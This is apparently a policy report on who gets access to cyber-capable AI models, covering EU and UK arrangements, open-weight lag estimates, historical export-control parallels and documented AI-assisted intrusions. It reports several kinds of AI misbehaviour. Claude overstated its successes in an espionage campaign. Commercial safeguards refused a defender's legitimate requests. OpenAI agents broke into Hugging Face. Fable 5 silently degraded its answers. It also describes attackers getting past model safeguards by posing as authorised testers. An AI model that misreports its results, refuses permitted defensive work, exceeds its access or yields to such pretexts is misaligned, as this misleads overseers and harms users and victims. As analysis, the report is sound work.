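The EU has more legal power over developers than Britain does. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including misuse for cyberattacks. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to request access to such a model to evaluate it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or ask the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

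These powers make it harder for a developer to ignore the Commission, but they do not give European defenders a model. An evaluation helps a regulator judge whether a company is managing the risks, but a power company that wants to search its own network needs continuing access. Withdrawing a model from the market would also leave European defenders without it, just as the American directive did. Anthropic allowed ENISA's tests under an agreement, and the Commission has not said whether the new powers influenced the company, though The Next Web treats the tests as an early trial of the AI Act.

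In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, the European Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to limit access to their models, but complains that they often do not reveal how they choose who gets it. It promises a European Blueprint by the end of 2026, written with ENISA, that will set criteria for different kinds of applicants, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. Applicants would have to meet security requirements. Developers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations that had received a model would share what they learned.

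This is a form of tiered access with public criteria, which answers the complaint that companies decide in private who gets access. However, the Blueprint will be guidance and will impose no new duties on developers, so a company that disliked the criteria could keep using its own. The Commission does offer an indirect incentive to follow it. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act already lists gradual access as one way to reduce risk, so a developer that followed the Blueprint could presumably cite it as part of its compliance.

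The Blueprint should also say what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government cuts off a model. The Commission is considering joint procurement, in which EU countries would buy access together. This could help small states that a developer might otherwise leave until last. By the end of the year, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to open a secure platform where public authorities and infrastructure operators can test AI tools on simulated networks. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform will be most useful to those that already have access to a model.

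### Who can take the models away

By November OpenAI was supplying several European agencies, NATO and Ukraine. OpenAI's announcement describes the purpose of each arrangement but not the contract terms. This table combines that information with what is known about the British and EU arrangements.

| User | Access | Granted by | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Mythos Preview, Astra models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Testing of capabilities |
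| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Defensive use only |
| ENISA (EU) | GPT-6 Astra and other OpenAI models | OpenAI | Authorised security work |
| National cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI's cyber models | OpenAI | Authorised security work |
| NATO's Communications and Information Agency | OpenAI's advanced cyber models | OpenAI | Protection of NATO networks |
| Ukraine's digital ministry | Daybreak | OpenAI | Defence of civilian infrastructure |

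ENISA and Poland's response team, CERT Polska, have used OpenAI's models to find real flaws. NATO is the heaviest known user, at up to 300 billion tokens in a month. AISI would allow that many tokens for 3,000 attempts at taking over its first simulated company network. In November, participants in a NATO-linked exercise called Crossed Swords used Daybreak to build and run their own AI agents under human oversight. Tucker (2026) reported NATO's access to OpenAI's models that month in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. NATO is also a member of Project Glasswing, so it does not rely on one company.

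In every row, the developer granted access and can restrict or end it if a user breaks its general rules. The US government may also be able to restrict or end access through the export powers it used in June, although their legality is uncertain. Trump's June memorandum gives American military and intelligence agencies some protection against developers restricting or ending their access, but neither company has announced a similar guarantee for allied governments.

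Losing access would hurt some users more than others. If AISI lost access for a month, Britain would learn about a new model later, whereas Ukraine would lose a tool for repairing essential services under persistent attack. NATO's access is more secure than that of a small country dealing with OpenAI alone, because the US is a member and would damage its own alliance by cutting off NATO's networks. But the June directive stopped even some NSA analysts from using Mythos 5, so the US government does not always foresee or avoid harm to its own side.

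### Bargain, download or build

Countries without access can try to negotiate for it. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, distinguishes between aligning with a superpower and working with other middle-sized countries. A government that aligns with the United States or China might offer public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced models. This may suit some countries, but it does not guarantee them the newest model in a crisis. Chatham House prefers that middle-sized countries work together by sharing warnings, sending response teams to one another and negotiating as a group. They would have bargaining power because they are customers and because developers have their own interest in preventing widespread disruption.

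The EU has about 450 million consumers and can fine AI companies, but it still waited five months for access to Mythos. A country with a small market and no power to fine them can expect to wait longer, unless it has something a developer wants, as Britain did with AISI. International coordination is more promising for sharing warnings than for getting access to models. Technical bodies in the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere already exchange information about AI risks, and Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private emergency channels between governments and companies.

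A second choice is to download an open-weight model, which no company or government can switch off once it is running on a country's own computers. Hugging Face turned to one after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help in analysing the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, Aspen Digital reports. AISI had judged that model to be four to seven months behind the frontier. The EU's action plan already advises organisations to start using the models they can get, including open-source ones, to look for flaws.

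One disadvantage of open models is that they can be hard to trust. In early July six of the seven best were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital, which notes concerns about censorship, tampering and espionage. Running a model on a closed network keeps sensitive data from leaving, but it can't rule out a weakness hidden in the model. A country also needs infrastructure to run the model on. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament quoted by Euronews (2026), said that Europe's dependency "is not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they rely on. European providers have only about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, according to The Record. Users who ran an open-weight model on rented American servers would still depend on decisions by the US government.

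The last choice is to build a frontier model. The Commission estimates that this would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. Its current commitments to AI for cybersecurity are much smaller, and include €200 million for research and a share of a €100 million fund for strategic defence start-ups. By comparison, Meta alone was expected to spend around $125 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to The Record. The EU is also giving computing time to EUROPA, a group of organisations that will develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. BNP Paribas, a French bank, has expanded its partnership with the Paris company Mistral AI to prepare for powerful cyber models, heise reports. These projects could reduce Europe's dependence in the long run, but they are unlikely to help much with a head start measured in months.

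### How the two policies treat outsiders

Partner-only access protects people in countries without the model, since users in Lisbon and Nairobi can install the same updates as users in Chicago. But American partners have little reason to examine a foreign tax office's software or a foreign water company's network setup. Most governments were still outside Project Glasswing even after it expanded in June.

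Tiered access suits these countries better because their security workers can apply without waiting for a company to pick them, and can help local organisations that American partners don't know about. OpenAI's approach to EU member states fits this aim, though its subsidised programme for frontline defenders started in the United States.

Neither policy protects foreign defenders from losing access under an American order. A Portuguese water company that relied on Daybreak would lose it if the Commerce Department treated OpenAI as it treated Anthropic in June, and switching to Mythos would not help if the order covered both. If the company had let its other tools and skills lapse, it would be worse off than one that had never used either model. Its best protection is to keep an open-weight model installed and tested on machines it controls while it uses the American one.

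## The argument that attackers will get the tools anyway

The open-weight model that a water company keeps in reserve is just as easy for its attackers to download. OpenAI's case for tiered access depends on this kind of spread. Set out as steps, the argument in its action plan runs:

1. Expert hacking ability will spread from the leading AI laboratories to other developers.
2. Criminals and hostile states will adopt whatever tools they can get.
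3. Models weaker than the best ones already help them.
4. So restricting the best models mainly disarms defenders.

OpenAI asserts the first three steps directly. It says that cyber-capable AI will almost certainly become available worldwide and that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give attackers a meaningful advantage. The fourth step is a blunt version of OpenAI's objection to limiting the models to a few partners.

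Others start from similar premises but favor different policies. Matthew Ferren, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, expects adversaries to get advanced AI eventually and wants as many defenders as possible to have it first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, argued in August that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. It then let anyone download its model. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, thinks that many models could have done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and that nothing can stop someone who wants to attack with an open model.

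If the same premises can lead one company to vet its users and another to publish its model, the premises alone don't determine which policy is right. That also depends on how long the tools take to spread and how much the best models add to what attackers already have.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers can measure one part of the spread fairly well, namely how long open-weight models take to match the skill of the best closed models, which users reach only through the developer. The main estimate for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated the delay for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling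 every six months, safety researchers find* reports a fourth estimate, from Lyptus Research.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, offensive cyber tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
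| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For the short tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems. It then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

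The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open models released between January and September 2025, but it is still considerable. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind it can (2^(4/4.7)), and about 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind can (2^(7/4.7)).

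Epoch AI's general figure comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Open models trailed by 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average delay at about three months (*Open-weight models*). The general figure is a poor measure of the gap in hacking ability, since an open model can be closer to the frontier in mathematics or writing than in hacking.

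All these estimates could be too high or too low. AISI did little to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly understated their abilities. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Private tests can also make open models look weaker than they are, because testers may run the models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and a company may run a model badly.

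Past delays may also be a bad guide to future ones. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* puts Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol well above the earlier trend in cyber skills, which makes it hard to say how soon open models will match them. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was still far from matching them. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get from a known flaw to a working exploit, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, according to NIST, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Schneier had written that Kimi K3 rivals its American competitors, but it clearly did not on this test.

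GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Barry's figure of six to seven months is less alarming. If counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, it gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic asked whether the model could build complete exploits on its own, and a model can do that and still score lower overall. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting Z.ai's release as dangerous, but CAISI, which has no products to sell, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

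By Anthropic's assessment, the first Glasswing partners had a little under five months before anyone with enough computing power could run something comparable. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to need another 6 to 12 months, but one needed less than three. The first premise is therefore well supported, and the delay is a matter of months. But GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a much harder network than the ones Mythos Preview faced in April, so open models are catching up to a level that the leading models have already passed.

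### How the capability gets out

Attackers gain the widest access to these tools when a developer publishes a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. Z.ai then published it under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The period of partner-only access was very short, about as long as a serious flaw takes to patch on average, by Anthropic's figures.

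Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require the original developer's cooperation. A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed that models copied this way perform worse than the original and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true and gives the cyber skills of GLM-5.1 as an example. Developers can try to stop the copying, but doing so may harm honest customers. Ferren writes that Anthropic apologised in June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently giving limited answers to users it suspected of copying.

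Theft of the model's parameters would be the most damaging way for attackers to get the tools, because the thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. However, this risk depends less on the choice between the two policies than the other risks do. Partners and vetted users send requests to a model that stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, so adding users does not give them copies of the model.

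The last route is to misuse the model without stealing it. An attacker can take over a legitimate account, pass the checks under a false identity or find a jailbreak. The number of users matters a good deal here because each additional account is another that an attacker can steal.

Attackers may not need an equal model. Much of a system's performance comes from its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. Schneier reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's results in finding flaws by using a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness. That supports his view for one important task. But finding a flaw is a smaller job than turning it into an exploit or taking over a network, and the measured gap between models was wide on those tasks.

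### What "anyway" leaves out

The weak step in the argument is the move from the first three premises to the fourth. Even if attackers will eventually have a capability, they may not have it now. If they could get an equally capable model on the day a developer released one, whatever the developer did, checking users would be as pointless as choosing partners, and OpenAI might as well publish its models. OpenAI doesn't believe this. It plans to turn a "temporary capability lead" into a lasting advantage for defenders before attackers catch up. Like Anthropic, it relies on that delay, but the two companies disagree about how many defenders should use the models in the meantime.

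A delay helps most when the restricted model can do things that the available ones cannot. The evidence suggests that this gap varies with the target. The testing company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, with an open DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks it had built, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on WIRED. The OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the goals overall and DeepSeek 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could pay for at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

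AISI's Zero Energy range, which the two Astra models solved and GPT-5.6 Sol could not, suggests the opposite. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Repeated attempts with a cheap model would be a poor substitute for that, especially on a network where someone is monitoring the alarms.

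Restriction therefore does little to protect a badly defended organisation, whose attackers already have adequate tools, and more to protect a well-defended one. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal groups are not usually held up by any single task that only the best model can do. He says they would gain more from an adequate model that helps with many tasks and runs on their own machines, where no provider can see what they are doing. His account of what criminals want is persuasive, but they still have to use the model well. GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes its consultant Jason Baker, who had seen users of Russian-language forums discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken. He also thought that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs in circulation weren't very good.

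The third premise also counts against the conclusion. If a mid-tier model is useful to a criminal, it is also useful to a hospital, and partner-only access to Mythos doesn't take it away from either of them. "Disarms" fits better when a rule or safeguard removes something a defender would otherwise have had. This happened to Hugging Face in July, when the safeguards on commercial models left it to defend itself with GLM-5.2. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of that tool as well. The safeguards got in the way because they could not identify Hugging Face as a defender. Vetting users for more permissive models addresses this problem directly, while a short list of partners helps only those on it.

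Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same tools. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He notes that a ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's data and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. If he is right, a hospital gains less than its attackers when both get the same model on the same day, so it needs to get the model well before they do.

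Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has made the boldest argument that the delay was worth little. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of new harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been released openly in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written on 30 October after a surge of serious flaws and reported break-ins, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

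His inference has a gap, regardless of the October news. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Glasswing's partners had been repairing flaws for almost five months, and every defender had been warned. One would expect a quiet September whether the dangers had been exaggerated or the head start had worked, so it is little evidence of what would have happened in April, when nobody had prepared.

Wide access could shorten the delay before attackers get the tools, because more users mean more accounts to steal and more answers for a rival to train on. How much this matters is unclear. GLM-5.3 reached its level while Mythos was restricted, but Z.ai's engineers had other sources of progress, and strong general models such as GPT-5.5 were on public sale.

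Attackers can also learn from defenders' fixes, even without access to the defenders' model. Epoch AI took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already visible in its public code but had not yet reached users. Using GLM-5.3, it turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the example Lambert describes, an attacker could take files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a website. Attackers can study fixes this way under either policy, but equipping more defenders will produce more fixes.

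### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Governments have tried before to keep a security technology from their adversaries while leaving it available to everyone else. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, American software makers could sell ordinary products abroad only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one by trying possible values on a network of computers for eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has 2⁸⁸ times as many.

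Strong encryption spread despite US export restrictions. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products made outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

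Under the export rules, American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and foreign customers who bought the American versions got weaker encryption. Many web servers kept supporting that encryption for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it. But the rules also slowed the adoption of strong encryption in everyday software, which gave the intelligence services that had wanted the controls several more years of readable messages.

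This episode best fits the claim that restriction disarms defenders, but the comparison with AI holds only in part. Mathematicians had published the methods behind strong encryption, so a competent programmer anywhere could write a new version. Nobody can rebuild Mythos from a published paper, and training a rival takes a great deal of money, computing power and skill. The comparison becomes close only once somebody publishes an equally capable model, because people can then copy its parameters as freely as they copied Zimmermann's program. The harm from a leak also differs, since a leaked model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers, while encryption can only help them hide their messages.

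### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The second attempt concerned hacking tools themselves. In December 2013, the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added rules on what they called intrusion software. They were worried about companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, which sold governments software for spying on people's phones and computers. The new rules covered products for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Each country had to write the rules into its own law.

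When the US Commerce Department published its draft in May 2015, security companies objected that it covered their daily work. A penetration tester uses software that delivers exploits, and a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company may have to send it the technology for building one. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The same year, HP stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers were to demonstrate flaws so that makers could fix them, because the rules were difficult to comply with. The US government dropped its draft and reopened the negotiations. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to intrusions, and an American version took effect only in 2022.

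Meanwhile the spyware trade continued, often with official permission. Italy let Hacking Team export under a broad licence until 2016. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, was not a member and issued its own licences. Some of the technology also spread without a licence. In July 2015 an intruder published Hacking Team's internal files, which included exploits for flaws that had no fix, and criminals were using the exploits within days.

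Wassenaar is the closer comparison, because the technology really could break into computers and attackers and defenders differed in their purpose. Its controls defined the tools by what they do, so they covered defenders as well as spyware sellers. The 2017 exemptions shifted the focus to why someone was sharing the technology, which is also the basis of tiered access. But OpenAI and Anthropic can watch how customers use their models and switch them off, while a government that licensed spyware could do neither afterwards. The parallel is therefore strongest for a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai can no longer withdraw, and weakest for one that stays with its developer.

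Corrections also came slowly under Wassenaar, where researchers waited four years for their exemption. By contrast, Anthropic replaced its closed list of partners with an application programme in six months, and the Commerce Department withdrew its directive on Fable and Mythos in 18 days. Open models are only months behind, so a four-year wait would have far outlasted the lead that the restriction was meant to protect.

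## How attackers have used AI so far

Attackers were using AI models to carry out intrusions months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The first large case on record is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

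The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). It broke into some of them. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work on its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

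That percentage measures the amount of work, which is a poor guide to who made the important decisions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

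Even so, this was a large change from what CrowdStrike had described only a month earlier. CrowdStrike's examples in Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI a target-rich zone for cyber attackers in 2025* (2025) mostly show AI as an assistant, with people still carrying out the intrusions. A North Korean group used it to write false CVs, to fake job interviews and to do the work of the employees the group impersonated. Iranian hackers used it to write phishing messages, and ordinary criminals used it to write scripts and malicious programs.

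Anthropic could see what the attackers asked and what Claude did, so the evidence about Claude's role is good. The evidence about the victims is weaker, because Anthropic did not name them and outsiders cannot check how much the group stole.

Anyone could buy access to Claude Code, so the group did not have to get around partner-only or tiered access. Anthropic stopped the campaign by monitoring its users and banning the accounts.

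### From the cloud to a zero-day

On 28 November 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, the security company Sysdig observed an intruder taking over a company's account in Amazon's cloud. Sysdig published its analysis the following February. The intruder found working login keys in a storage folder the company had left open to the public, and had administrator rights about eight minutes later, according to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026). The intruder then used the company's AI models and started a powerful machine at the company's expense.

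Sysdig had no record of the intruder's conversations with a model, so it inferred from traces that the intruder had used one. The code appeared very quickly, and its error handling was unusually thorough. The intruder also tried account numbers and a code repository that did not exist, and language models often invent such things. One session was named "claude-session", but anyone can choose that name. These traces are convincing evidence that a model wrote code for the attack, but they don't show which model or how many decisions a person made.

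Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and that the customer had misconfigured its storage, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. That fairly explains how the intruder got in. AI is probably part of the reason the intruder moved so quickly afterwards.

In May 2026 Google reported the more unusual case of a criminal group with an exploit for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The flaw let an attacker get past the second check at login. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but its own mistakes probably hindered the plan. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a fix. The case is the best-known example in Google Threat Intelligence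 Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws on investigations of break-ins and on data from Google's Gemini models, and describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers.

SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says only that it believes the attackers developed the exploit with AI. Google does not think they used Gemini, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Unfortunately, nobody has publicly identified the model, so we cannot tell whether the attackers needed a leading one to find unknown flaws, which is the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

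Most misuse that developers see is less dramatic. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each user did to a standard catalogue of attack methods. It concluded that high-risk users now stood out for orchestration, meaning how well they organised the work they gave to AI, rather than for technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught using its own models, so it cannot show how common such misuse is, and it probably misses the most careful attackers.

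Two security companies described cases in which the attackers again presented their work as legitimate testing. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) examines a set of criminal tools that researchers disclosed on 2 June. ZeroFox judges that the attackers probably called the work a red-team exercise to get past a model's safeguards. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an operation in which AI agents took over 85 accounts by guessing passwords. The agents also reviewed code samples for flaws but produced no confirmed exploits. The break-ins came from flaws that standard testing could have found.

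Tenable calls it a novel technique to pretend that an attack is an authorised test, but GTG-1002 used much the same story a year before ARTEX and its rivals became widespread. The story has worked repeatedly, which shows that a user's stated purpose means little without a check on who the user is.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

By autumn 2026 attackers could download an agentic attack framework and no longer had to build their own. This software lets a language model carry out the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. It turns the operator's instructions into tasks, gives the model tools for scanning and breaking into systems, and uses the results of one step to plan the next.

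The best-documented framework is ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and said it was only for authorised penetration tests. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each operator connects it to one.

On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's rights, in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that these were the fastest cases, not an average. The FBI also said the tool let people with minimal expertise attack several organisations at once.

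iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* brings together four campaigns:

- A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks, and exposed personal data on about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
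- A group aligned with China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, attacked customers of ConnectWise, whose software IT providers use to manage their clients' systems.
- A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries.

The largest figures in these accounts are easy to misread. The FBI said the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this figure counts attempts to sign in. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7 per cent, though even a low success rate can be profitable when an attempt costs little. For Vapor Panda, iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140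 breached targets in 11 days. Both cite CrowdStrike, so the figures may count different things, such as organisations and individual systems.

Amazon got the closest look at how attackers direct these agents. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents attacked decoy systems that Amazon had disguised as services for reaching language models. The agents' requests contained their own working notes, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The main campaign stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid online service. The agents tested and pooled the stolen keys, then used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

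People still set the aims. Operators told the agents which countries to search and in what order, to prefer companies' live systems to hobby projects, and to leave targets in mainland China alone. Amazon linked the activity with moderate confidence to several groups connected to China. The notes are good evidence of what the operators wanted but weaker evidence of what the agents achieved, because Amazon could not verify the claims in them about other people's systems, and Claude had overstated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign.

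Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Some of these may have belonged to legitimate testers, and firewalls probably hid other panels from the researchers.

CISA followed with a bulletin on 30 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, or 1 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It named ARTEX and four other frameworks: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes CISA as saying it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Because CISA dealt with these incidents itself, its account is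 strong evidence that attackers are using the frameworks against American public bodies. But CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were involved, so outsiders cannot judge how common or serious they were.

### Which models did the work

ARTEX can run on Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found Chinese models most often, with DeepSeek's Flash family by far the most common. The FBI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributed this to their "balance of capabilities, relatively low cost and lack of observable guardrails" when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

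Restricting Mythos or Astra could not have kept these attackers from using DeepSeek's models. The attackers also do not seem to have looked for the most capable model available. The more capable GLM-5.3 had been free to download for weeks before the FBI's warning, yet they still mostly used the cheaper DeepSeek models. This fits Saxe's view that criminals need an adequate model more than the best one.

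However, the FBI counted which models the attackers used but did not say which ones succeeded. The attacker in the South Korean bank case also used Claude Code agents, and the thieves in Amazon's records were collecting keys to commercial models. In such cases, the developer can still cut off the account.

Stolen keys also threaten tiered access, since a thief with a vetted defender's key could use a more permissive model. Amazon has recorded thefts of keys from gateways and other software that companies use to build services on AI models. The security companies that build OpenAI's models into their products would have to protect such keys.

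No published account identifies Mythos or Astra as an attacker's tool. Attackers may not have needed such models, or the restrictions may have kept the models away from them. According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and it creates a lot of suspicious traffic. Cheap models were good enough for those targets, but the cases provide much less evidence about well-defended networks, where a restricted model would help an attacker most.

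### Whether attacks have become faster

Several companies' measurements of attack speed help to separate the effect of AI from older trends. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, compares the date a flaw is fixed with the date of the first known attack on it. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time a criminal intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. Google also counts the zero-days that attackers use each year, and Amazon measures how long its new decoys stay untouched.

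| Measure | Observer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between a fix and the first known attack | Mandiant | 63 days (2018–19) | 5 days (2023) |
| Zero-days used in attacks | Google | Fewer than 80 (2024) | 90 (2025) |
| Average breakout time | CrowdStrike | 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) |
| Median time to the first attack on AI software at a new decoy | Amazon | 19.5 hours (2024) | 107 minutes (2026) |

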